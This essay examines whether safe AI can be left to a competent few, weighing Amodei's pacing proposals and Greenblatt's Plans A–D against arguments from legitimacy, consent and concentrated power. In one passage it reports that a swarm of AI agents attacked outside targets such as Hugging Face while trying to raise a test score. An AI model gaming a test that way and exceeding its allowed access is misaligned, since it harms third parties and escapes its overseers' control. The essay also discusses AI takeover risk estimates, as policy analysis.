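# Should Safe AI Be Left to a Competent Few? Objections from Legitimacy and Concentrated Power

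## What it means to rely on a competent few

In debates about AI risk, "advanced AI" usually means systems that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A system at that level is called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and one far beyond it is called superintelligence. Several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are trying to build both. Many researchers inside and outside those companies fear that such systems could escape human control, or that someone could use them to do enormous harm. Alignment is the work of making an AI do what its makers intend.

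One view is that AI will turn out well only if nearly everybody behaves well, including governments, firms, scientists and voters. Another is that a competent minority could be enough, meaning a small set of laboratories, officials and experts whose care and skill make up for what the rest of the world gets wrong. Few people consider the second view an ideal. Those who hold it tend to do so because they think a lot has to go right and society seems able to do little.

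### Why anyone would settle for a few

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists what the first premise requires in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (posted as So8res, 2022). There has to be a way to use an early AGI to keep the world safe, and a leading organisation has to know of it and have time to carry it out. Researchers have to foresee every lethal technical problem. Managers at the organisation that gets there first have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and nobody there may leak the technology or leave to build a rival version. Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 per cent.

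A company's own safety plan can also depend on conditions that must all hold. According to *We need breadth first AI safety plans*, a 2026 post, Google's safety plan of April 2025 has at least eight. If each of eight conditions had a 90 per cent chance of holding, and they were independent, all eight would hold only about 43 per cent of the time (0.9 to the eighth power).

But assuming independence is too pessimistic, as Soares grants, because a world able to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. If a single common cause settled all eight conditions together, the chance of meeting them all would rise back to 90 per cent. That chance therefore depends heavily on the common cause, which Soares takes to be humanity's general competence.

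Civilizational adequacy is the ability of society as a whole to handle a danger well. Joe Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), uses the phrase "civilizational competence" and breaks it into three abilities: developing new levels of AI capability safely, tracking and forecasting the risk, and holding back when the risk is too high.

The case that society lacks these abilities rests partly on analogy. Soares cites the COVID-19 pandemic, when, by his account, the US government blocked private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), the head of the French think tank CeSIA gives more direct evidence, reporting that about 40 members of the US Congress, some 7 per cent, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and that screening synthetic DNA orders, a cheap precaution experts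 have urged for years, was still not mandatory. The writer is a professional advocate and tells readers to discount for that. The same post reports that the number of those members has been doubling roughly every five and a half months, which suggests that Congress was slow to start rather than permanently unable to respond.

Whether a late start is good enough depends on how fast AI advances and how long institutions take to build. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), thinks that even a nimble and competent government would struggle if AI went from ordinary to overwhelming in a year or two. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of OpenAI's framework for governing frontier AI, concludes that most of what the framework needs in order to work does not yet exist, including the measurement methods,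 the definitions of danger thresholds and the bodies that would carry out the assessments.

Soares's list leaves open the possibility that a few people could do the job instead, because he allows that some items trade off against each other. Good enough technical work, for instance, might remove the need for worldwide coordination. A laboratory can control some items on the list, such as whom it hires, how it guards its secrets and whether it listens to people who raise alarms. But other items depend on outsiders. No laboratory can guarantee that its rivals will be years behind or unusually cautious, or that governments will not intervene clumsily and ruin a good plan.

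The hope also assumes that the danger will have decisive moments at which skilled people can act. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, guesses in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that if AI turns out badly, the cause will probably instead be a "hot mess" of many smaller failures with no single event to blame. A careful few could do much less about a disaster of that sort.

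### Three versions of the idea

The version that people most often have in mind is a careful company ahead of its rivals. A company six months ahead can spend up to six months on safety before anyone catches up, time that a company level with its rivals doesn't have. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a world of this kind, in which one or more companies that are somewhat concerned about alignment gather as much computing power and influence as they can in order to speed up, and plan to use the time they gain on alignment later. Another way to make time for safety is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing in 2026, as the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*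 (2026) notes.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, thinks a lead of some months probably isn't long enough. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he says that developers will probably have to halt and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps redo some of the training, and that these delays add up.

In a second version, officials do the work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyses a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development. The project would continuously assess whether it was on track to control systems more intelligent than people, stay able to turn back if it was not, and plan from the beginning for the world after AGI. Strict reporting rules would keep those in charge informed. Centralising development would end the race between American companies, but not the race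 with other countries. It would also shift responsibility for good judgement from a few executives to a few officials and their advisers.

The third version relies on experts in several institutions: safety staff in companies, outside evaluators, and civil servants who understand the technology. It doesn't require anyone at the top to be careful. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, described the smallest form of this in *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025). He imagines a company that pays lip service to the danger but employs ten people who take it seriously. They have little political capital, and the company keeps them only because that is easier than firing them. Shlegeris thinks ten such people, if thoughtful, could still reduce the risk substantially, particularly with help from outside researchers.

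Several readers of that post were unconvinced. One argued that almost anything useful disrupts other people's work, and that ten safety researchers picked at random would probably accomplish little. Another worried that companies would learn to stop hiring people who cause trouble. The network's outside members also face limits. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for a report on the risk of losing control of their systems. One of its staff recalls in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) that the evaluators had to justify each question in advance and that the companies could redact what they shared. METR's first attempt to test a company's defences from the inside involved a single employee, who could not tell even a manager how it was going for three weeks.

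### How much outside support each version assumes

In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, graded plans for avoiding an AI takeover by the political will behind them. Plan A has the most and Plan D has little. The AI Futures Project used the same letters in its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, to which Greenblatt contributed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as TheZvi, summarizes each plan in one line in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The table follows these later descriptions, and its last column states what they imply about support.

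| Grade | What happens | Who else has to go along |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | The US and China agree to slow AI development and check on each other | Both governments, and eventually every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply |
| Plan B | The US tries to sabotage rival projects abroad to buy time | The US government and those who fund it and carry out its orders |
| Plan C | A leading company spends its lead on safety | The company's staff and investors, and a government that mostly stays out |
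| Plan D | Companies race while a handful of worried employees do what they can | Hardly anyone, beyond employers who tolerate them |

The careful company belongs to Plan C, and the expert network, in its most minimal form, is Plan D. A government project fits best under Plan B, though one could also operate within a Plan A agreement. Plan A does not really rely on a competent minority, because it requires whole governments to act well for about a decade.

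*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports Greenblatt's first rough estimates of the risk of an AI takeover as about 45 per cent under Plan D and about 7 per cent under Plan A. His later figure for Plan A is about 19 per cent. These are one forecaster's judgements, and the Plan A estimate is especially uncertain because it nearly tripled in under a year. But Plan D remained much riskier than Plan A after the revision. That is awkward for anyone who likes the idea of a self-sufficient few, because Plan D requires the least from the outside world.

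The lower grades are still worth considering because they may be the only ones available. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Shlegeris likewise defends planning for ten people because, if AGI comes soon, there may not be the political will for more.

### Legitimacy, consent and support

According to the head of CeSIA, "political will" on this scale means the will of roughly 100 to 1,000 people who set policy, enforce it or shape how others talk about it, not the will of the public. Plan A could in principle go ahead if those people were convinced, even if most citizens were barely consulted.

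Legitimacy here means the right to make decisions that bind or endanger others, whether or not people recognise that right. Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among those affected, that a decision-maker has that right. The essay *Alignment is not enough* imagines a firm called Onus that announces an AGI certain to do whatever Onus intends. Nobody elected Onus or its shareholders to represent humanity. If the AGI persuaded most people that Onus should be in charge, Onus would have high perceived legitimacy but no more right to decide than before, especially if some of the persuasion was deceitful.

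Now suppose that Onus gives up control. The essay suggests a council of states that could use the AGI only by unanimous agreement, with each member holding part of the key. This council would have a better claim to decide than a company, because its authority would come from existing governments. Even so, if it adopted a sound plan drafted by the AGI, many people might reject the plan because they mistrusted technology companies or found a plan from a machine too strange.

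Public consent is agreement by those affected, given directly or through representatives they can remove. Political support is the backing of voters, legislators, staff, funders and allies that lets a decision-maker stay in place and get others to comply. Onus could have support without consent if it had loyal engineers, patient investors and a friendly president but never consulted the public. A council could have consent but lose support if voters approved it through their governments and one powerful member then withdrew. Greenblatt's scale measures something close to political support.

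Power is concentrated when very few people control the decisions that matter and others cannot check or remove them. A company that is far ahead technically does not meet this definition if courts and regulators can still stop it. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo fears that a handful of chief executives, or one president, could command armies of AI systems cleverer than any human staff. Relying on a careful company comes uncomfortably close to this, because that approach gains time by gathering computing power and influence in a few hands.

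### Three questions that people run together

*Alignment is not enough* addresses whether the minority has a right to decide, whether its power is dangerous, and whether it can stay in place. Onus's shareholders were not elected, so they may lack the right to decide. Its leaders probably rose by single-mindedly pursuing narrow aims and would be poor at restraint, which could make their power dangerous. The US government might find a national-security reason to seize the AGI, so Onus might not keep its position. Any one of these arguments could succeed even if the other two failed.

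If Onus's leaders really were restrained, the danger might be small, but they would still be deciding for people who never authorised them. An elected government running its own project has a much stronger claim to decide, but it could be more dangerous. Kokotajlo observes that a president can do little with nuclear weapons against opponents at home, whereas superintelligence would be extremely effective in domestic politics. Shlegeris's ten employees, by contrast, threaten nobody, and their employer could dismiss them at any time.

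Good results do not settle whether rule by a few is legitimate either, at least for Barak, who writes that a future under a small group of unelected people would be bad even if everyone were materially well off. Someone who cares only about survival and prosperity will disagree, and no experiment can decide between them. Nor can an opinion poll, because it measures perceived legitimacy. Evidence can help more with the other two questions. What AI would let a few people do, and which checks would remain, is partly a technical question and partly an institutional one. Whether a careful group can last is a prediction, which the record of companies and governments under pressure can support or undermine.

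The answers affect one another. People comply more readily with decision-makers they think are entitled to decide, so perceived legitimacy helps a minority keep its position. If outsiders can remove the minority, it is less dangerous, but its position is also less secure, including against outsiders who would handle AI worse.

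## The case for leaving the decisions to a careful few

The belief that those who know best should rule is at least as old as Plato, who wanted philosophers to govern the ideal city. The political scientist Robert Dahl called it guardianship, meaning rule by a minority said to be better qualified in knowledge and virtue. Dahl argued against it, though he regarded it as the perennial alternative to democracy.

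The version that people apply to AI is more modest than Plato's. It covers a limited set of decisions over what may be only a few years, and it runs roughly like this:

1. The stakes are extreme, and some mistakes may be impossible to undo.
2. Few people have the knowledge needed to avoid those mistakes, and most of them work at frontier developers or closely with them.
3. Legislatures move too slowly to make the decisions in time.
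4. Only a few actors control the choices that matter, such as when to train a model, release it or hold it back.
5. Therefore those actors should decide, at least for now.

In three 2026 essays, Anthropic's Dario Amodei defended a version of each of the four premises. His conclusion is narrower than the argument's. He wants companies like his to act early and governments to take over much of the decision-making.

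### Amodei's argument

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), compares American politics to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In four years, he writes, AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He grants that legislatures are often slow for good reason, because governments have grave powers they shouldn't use in haste.

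Amodei's evidence on knowledge includes Anthropic's own mistakes with its voluntary safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. He says in a footnote that when such rules are a fixed list, requirements that matter very little can take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest dangers turn out to be missing from the list. A company can rewrite its list more easily than a legislature can, so Anthropic at first asked mainly for transparency laws, such as California's SB 53. These make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that legislators can target later rules better.

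By June he thought it was time for those later rules, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models were a real danger to cybersecurity. He proposed treating AI models like aircraft. Qualified third parties would test the most powerful ones, and the government could block any that posed unacceptable risks. The testing would be mandatory, which went further than President Trump's executive order, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted.

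Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was more worried, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents, trying to raise their score on a test, had attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The swarm did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable one with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it allowed even an extra year or two for alignment work.

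In Amodei's view, a careful company can contribute to a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains that such a company can show that responsible practices are workable and then use competition to spread them. He does not mean a plan to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. His main example is recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he reports, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

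The method works best for the leading company. Amodei admits that leading also speeds up the whole field, but he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

### What he wants the few to do, and for how long

The September plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for its rivals. Second, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses as the most feasible of those agreements, shared testing before release as harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI as harder still.

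Amodei calls the middle step "Democratic Coordination", where "democratic" describes the countries in which the companies are based. In the September outline, the companies do the coordinating, with government support where the law obstructs them. In November, he described the step as democratic governments and industry governing the pace together. In both versions, the public takes part mainly through the governments it elects. But he also writes that society must have a say in how AI is used, and that slower progress would leave more time for public deliberation.

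The November essay turns the plan into five principles for legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the first four at length, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, summarises the last:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
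- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block releases and even internal training runs.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
- A qualified agency would hold back models that reached certain levels of capability without matching safety and security.

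Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs analyst who writes about the AI industry, thinks these powers come close to a licence to train. He contrasts them with an essay OpenAI's leaders published the same day, which calls for shared limits on superintelligence but does not name a role for government or a means of enforcement.

Amodei doesn't fully trust governments either. The June proposal limits the power to block models to four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse) and calls for protection against political favouritism. In November he asked for a defined administrative process. He also said that American states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. He said that complying with regulation should not shield a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier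 Essay*). He writes that companies can become dangerous too, citing the East India Company as one that took on some of the qualities of a state. He worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

Amodei defends early action by a few, not permanent rule by them, and anyone who quotes him in support of guardianship has to leave out most of what he proposes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic, and that the company would revise any that got in its way. This criticism fits the proposal for evaluators, whom Anthropic had already agreed to admit, better than it fits the November principles, because a public power to stop training runs would bind the leading company at least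 as tightly as its rivals. Until a legislature passes such a law, though, the companies will go on deciding, with no set end date.

### Why knowing better might carry authority

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. A few people may know best and hold the controls without anybody else having a reason to defer to them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a principle that could supply the missing premise.

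In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, known as the service conception, treats authority as a service to the people under it. Under its main condition, the normal justification thesis, someone has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by relying on your own judgement. A pilot, for example, already has good reason to avoid a collision. An air traffic controller can see all the aircraft nearby, so the pilot does better by obeying than by guessing, even when an instruction looks odd. The instruction replaces the pilot's own opinion about the best altitude rather than being weighed against it.

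Raz adds the further condition that acting correctly on the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker might pick better spouses for people than they pick for themselves, but that would not entitle the matchmaker to order anyone to marry.

A start-up about to publish a powerful model for anyone to download already has a reason not to help terrorists make a biological weapon. If a panel of specialists can judge that danger much more reliably than the start-up can, Raz's account gives the panel's ruling authority over the start-up. The account would give the same panel little or no authority over how fast AI should replace jobs or who should share in the profits, since people have strong reasons to settle such things for themselves. It would also give the panel no authority over a rival team that understood the danger equally well. Raz's account supports expert authority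 in narrow technical areas, and the four dangers in Amodei's June proposal are plausible candidates. But Amodei would have the government issue orders about those dangers, on the advice of outside testers.

Raz's thesis is also difficult to apply to a laboratory because it is about directives. A company that trains a dangerous model exposes the public to a risk without directing them to do anything. People might do well to follow its safety advice, but the company would still need some other justification for exposing them to the risk.

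Philosophers also dispute Raz's account of legitimate authority. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the service conception cannot explain why democratic decisions are more likely to be sound than others, or why people might have a moral reason to comply with them apart from their results. If Rondel is right, a group could pass Raz's test and still lack something an elected government has.

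Democracies already leave some decisions to experts. Central bankers set interest rates without asking voters, and aviation regulators ground aircraft on technical advice that few passengers could follow. Most people accept both arrangements, so it may seem inconsistent to object when AI specialists make the technical decisions about AI.

The comparison works for a public agency. Congress created the Federal Reserve by statute, gave it goals and can rewrite the statute, and the Senate confirms its governors. No legislature has given frontier developers such a mandate. Karpf makes a similar point about embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors are there because the government requires it, and Karpf thinks the monitoring wouldn't work without the threat of heavy fines. The example of accepted delegation therefore supports the case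 for the agency that Amodei wants Congress to set up, but it doesn't help the companies' case before such an agency exists.

For those years, a defender can appeal to emergency. In a fire, people follow whoever seems to know the way out rather than vote on it. Many constitutions give governments extra powers in a crisis, usually with three limits: someone other than the person who gains the powers declares the emergency, the powers expire on a fixed date, and a court or legislature can review their use. In the early Roman republic, a consul, normally on the senate's advice, named a dictator to deal with a crisis, who served for at most six months.

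A company would break all of these limits if it announced an AI emergency, gave itself the leading role and decided when the danger had passed. A government could stay within them by declaring the emergency itself and giving a company defined tasks for a year, though the time limit might not hold. Under American law a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. A fixed term would be particularly hard to keep to during the arrival of superintelligence, because each new model could be a new reason to extend it.

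### How far each premise goes

When a mistake can't be undone, the natural response is caution. Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a set of principles for the race to AGI, says that in such cases he fears the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting. On that view, high stakes would justify giving a few people the power to stop a model more readily than the power to launch one.

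The premise also supports leaving the decisions to a competent minority only if competence can reduce the danger. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably an international agreement. If Lifland is right, the high stakes are a reason to involve more governments in the decision.

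**Rare knowledge.** People who know more can advise those who decide, so the rarity of their knowledge mainly supports giving them an advisory role. It would support giving them more power if they couldn't pass the knowledge on in time. Some of it is hard to pass on at present, but partly because companies keep it confidential, and they can't fairly use their own secrecy as a reason for others to defer to them.

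Specialists also disagree about the central policy questions. Amodei wants to hold back models that cross capability thresholds without adequate safeguards, while Lifland and colleagues would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Lifland expects the judgement calls to be contested whoever makes them, because the science of assessing AI risks is still poor. Given that, Lifland would rather have a government make the calls, despite its problems, than trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities in the public interest.

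The people who know most about Anthropic's models also gain most from selling them. This conflict of interest doesn't make their advice wrong, but it is a good reason to have somebody else check it. Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the November essay appeared less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut.

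Congress's handling of AI in 2026 supports the claim that legislatures are slow. According to Khan, in the first week of June the White House issued an executive order on AI, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules, and two members of Congress from opposing parties had a draft bill. In early December, according to Parekh, Senate Democrats were still preparing comprehensive legislation for the next Congress.

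The executive branch was much faster. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models and releasing them selectively. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. By Fortune's account, officials did this with few rules and little transparency. So the American government could act within weeks, though not in the orderly way Amodei asks for. This is a fair reason to worry about clumsy intervention, but it isn't evidence that only companies can move in time.

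Another weakness in the premise is that it compares the speed of Congress with the speed of AI development, which the companies set. If AI is outrunning Congress partly because developers are racing, their haste hardly entitles them to decide. Pacing would give legislatures more time, though perhaps not much. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. The slowness of legislatures therefore justifies interim action at most, and the justification is strongest when that action gives somebody else time to decide.

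As an alternative to leaving the decisions to Congress or the companies, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both frontier developers and national governments.

A handful of companies decide what to train and when to release it, but no single company controls the decision that matters most in Amodei's essays, which is whether the whole field slows down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the Hugging Face attack that developers might have to pace themselves. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed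 the statement, went further and called coordination necessary for survival, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Competition law may restrict companies that try to coordinate. An article in Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same, and argues that uncertainty about antitrust rules discourages such agreements. Altman says that OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, which is true of many precautions a company can take alone. But an industry-wide limit on the rate of progress could still raise antitrust concerns, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products.

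Only part of the premise holds up. These companies can't avoid making some important decisions now, so they have a duty to make them carefully. But this need to decide now doesn't show that they should keep making those decisions once somebody else can take over.

### If someone worse would do it

The premises often rest on a simpler thought, that refusing to build advanced AI would only leave it to less careful people. In a statement quoted in Lawfare, Anthropic has called its own existence "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. Amodei makes the same argument about countries when he writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

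If the prediction is correct, it can justify taking part. Someone might reasonably buy the only gun shop in town to keep it away from a reckless neighbour. The purchase could well make the town safer, but it wouldn't give the new owner a right to decide which of the townspeople go armed. The fact that one owner would be better than the other doesn't settle what either may impose on everyone else.

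The argument for taking part still depends on how a careful company affects its rivals. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's strategy spurs its rivals towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices, which is a bad trade if the best practices are still woefully inadequate. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the case for leading.

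The claim about rivals needs evidence too. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei would need to say which capabilities China might lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination. Any developer can also make this argument by claiming to be more careful than its rivals, and these claims can't all be true.

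If the argument succeeds, it should stop applying once the worse rival is no longer a threat. Saunders says that someone who joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler should have wanted to stop once Hitler was unlikely to get the bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its own effort, but hardly any colleagues followed. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A company that justifies its work by pointing to worse rivals also needs a condition for stopping when those rivals are no longer a threat.

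Saunders's first principle for high-risk decisions is to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow. A frontier AI company following this principle would use its position to get others a share in such decisions before they are settled.

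## The democratic objection: knowing best does not give a right to decide

Saunders's principle assumes that authority comes from something other than knowledge. The philosopher David Estlund has argued for that assumption at length. He asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), during a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan over whether people who understand economics should have more votes.

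### Why expertise needs a further premise

According to a post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Estlund accepts that some answers to political questions are true and that some citizens know more of these truths than others. He denies only that greater knowledge justifies giving those citizens power over everyone else. A dietitian may know better than her relatives what they should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to impose a diet on them.

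Estlund (2009) points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that even in medicine, where nobody would put a surgical decision to a vote, a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people never consented to the government that rules them, so political authority needs another basis, and expertise can't provide one without some further premise.

Estlund uses religion to test the principle that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. If it were true, Catholics would have the right to rule everyone else as long as Catholicism was correct, and if they were powerful enough, they could do so without anyone else believing that it was. The principle seems no more convincing when applied to economists or the staff of a frontier AI developer.

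Estlund's own premise is stricter, holding that nobody has legitimate power over others without a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view. Some views don't qualify. Someone who thinks their race should rule the others will reject any argument for equality, but that objection carries no moral weight. A view can still qualify if it is mistaken. Even if the pope has direct access to God's will, atheists aren't unreasonable to doubt it, so nobody may coerce them on grounds drawn from Catholic doctrine. Similarly, a group may have real expertise and still lack authority over people who reasonably doubt that expertise.

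The debate over voting shows how such a doubt can arise. Educated people might share some other trait that distorts their moral judgement. Caplan had controlled for race, class, gender and religion, but Estlund answers that these are the traits people now know to check for, and that there may be others. He doesn't need to show that others exist, only that a sensible citizen could suspect it. Such a trait is easy to find among frontier developers. Their staff have a financial interest, and most presumably took the job because they thought the technology worth building. A person who knows no machine learning can reasonably wonder how that affects their judgement.

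Estlund largely leaves open which views count as qualified, and critics have challenged this. Caplan, replying on Cato Unbound, thinks that "because I know best", when true, is a better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to a circular defence of democracy. Mulligan argues that the test would rule out every plausible form of government, including democracy. If Mulligan is right, Estlund hasn't shown why a majority may rule. A laboratory's claim to decide would be no stronger as a result, but there would be one less reason to reject it.

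Viehoff gives another reason, which doesn't depend on the test, in *Authority and Expertise* (2016). He accepts that political experts exist but argues that the only plausible purpose of obeying them is to make up for people's own unreliability. Obeying them therefore has to be something that unreliable people can do well. A voter who can't tell whether a model is safe probably can't tell which of several rival companies is right to call itself the careful one, so deferring to a company replaces one hard question with another. Raz's pilot doesn't face this problem because there are no competing control towers to choose from. A public licensing body could remove the need to choose among AI companies, but then people would be deferring to the body rather than to whichever company seemed wisest.

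### Dahl and the keepers of the bomb

Dahl tested the idea of guardianship on nuclear strategy, the case that suits it best. Few policies are as complicated, and none puts more people at risk, so if experts ought to rule anywhere, they ought to rule there. He made the argument in his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* and condensed it for a lecture in Chile, published as *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985). In his account, true guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and virtue, meaning the will and ability to pursue the public good.

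Dahl begins with the moral questions, drawing on a letter that the American Catholic bishops issued in 1983. Is it permissible to risk nuclear war to deter one? Which targets are allowed, when even a strike on military bases would kill millions of civilians? If Soviet missiles had already destroyed American cities, what would be the point of destroying Soviet ones? Would surrender ever be better than fighting on? Dahl notes that even the bishops' harshest critics never denied that nuclear policy requires moral judgements as well as technical ones. But he sees no reason to think that the small circle who made the policy had any special moral competence. They were trained in other things, and that training may even have dulled their moral sense.

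AI also raises questions of this kind, such as how much danger is worth accepting for faster cures, how much people who don't exist yet count, and which decisions should stay with human beings even if machines would make them better. Spending years training models doesn't make anyone a better judge of these questions.

Dahl also doubts that technical experts know as much as their position suggests. Knowledge is now so specialised that an expert in one field is a layman in most others. He suggests that anyone who claims a general science of government should explain what they would do in a dozen areas of policy and let specialists in each one assess the answers. Many supposedly technical judgements also rest on non-technical assumptions about how the world works.

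His best example is the American decision to put several independently targeted warheads on each missile. Critics, relying on little more than common sense, predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same and that arms control would become harder. Both predictions came true, and by 1985 the Pentagon was proposing that the two sides go back to single warheads. Whether a safety-minded company at the frontier will slow the AI race or speed it up similarly depends on how rivals react, which people who build AI have no special training in predicting.

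The story of the warheads shows that insiders needed to listen to critics, some of whom were presumably specialists themselves, but not that the average voter would have made a better decision.

### What expertise can and cannot settle

Dahl thought the defence of guardianship failed most clearly over risk. He imagines a choice between two nuclear strategies. One has a substantial chance of avoiding war indefinitely, but if war comes, nearly all Americans die. The other is much less likely to avoid war, but a war would kill perhaps a quarter of Americans. Experts cannot settle this choice, he says, because it depends on how people weigh the outcomes.

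An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a developer wants to train a powerful new model. Everybody accepts the specialists' estimate that it carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe and otherwise brings large benefits, such as new medicines. Everybody also scores those benefits at 100 points and leaving the model untrained at zero. They disagree only about how bad the catastrophe would be. One group, the patients, are ill and may not live to see the medicines if the work stops. They score the catastrophe at minus 2,000 points. The other group, the parents, are thinking of all the generations that would never be born, and score it at minus 10,000.

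| Group | Benefits (98% chance) | Catastrophe (2% chance) | Expected value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0.98 × 100 = 98 | 0.02 × −2,000 = −40 | +58 | Train |
| Parents | 0.98 × 100 = 98 | 0.02 × −10,000 = −200 | −102 | Don't train |

Neither group has made an arithmetic mistake or misread the evidence. At a 2 per cent risk, training is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the catastrophe would be less than 49 times as bad as the benefits would be good (98 divided by 2). No experiment on the model can show whether a person ought to put that figure above or below 49.

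Specialists could still settle the disagreement in some cases. On these scores, even the patients would refuse if the risk were above about 4.8 per cent, and even the parents would agree if it were below about 1 per cent. So if better tests showed that the true risk was 10 per cent, both groups would refuse, and if they showed it was 0.5 per cent, both would agree. If the risk were between about 1 and 4.8 per cent, the groups would still disagree, however good the tests were.

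Specialists can also find options that nobody had considered. Suppose they found that a year's delay would cut the risk to 0.5 per cent but reduce the benefit by 10 points. The patients' expected value would rise from 58 to about 80, and the parents' would be about 40, so both groups would choose to wait and then train. This is probably the best argument for giving safety researchers a great deal of influence, though other people would still set the scores.

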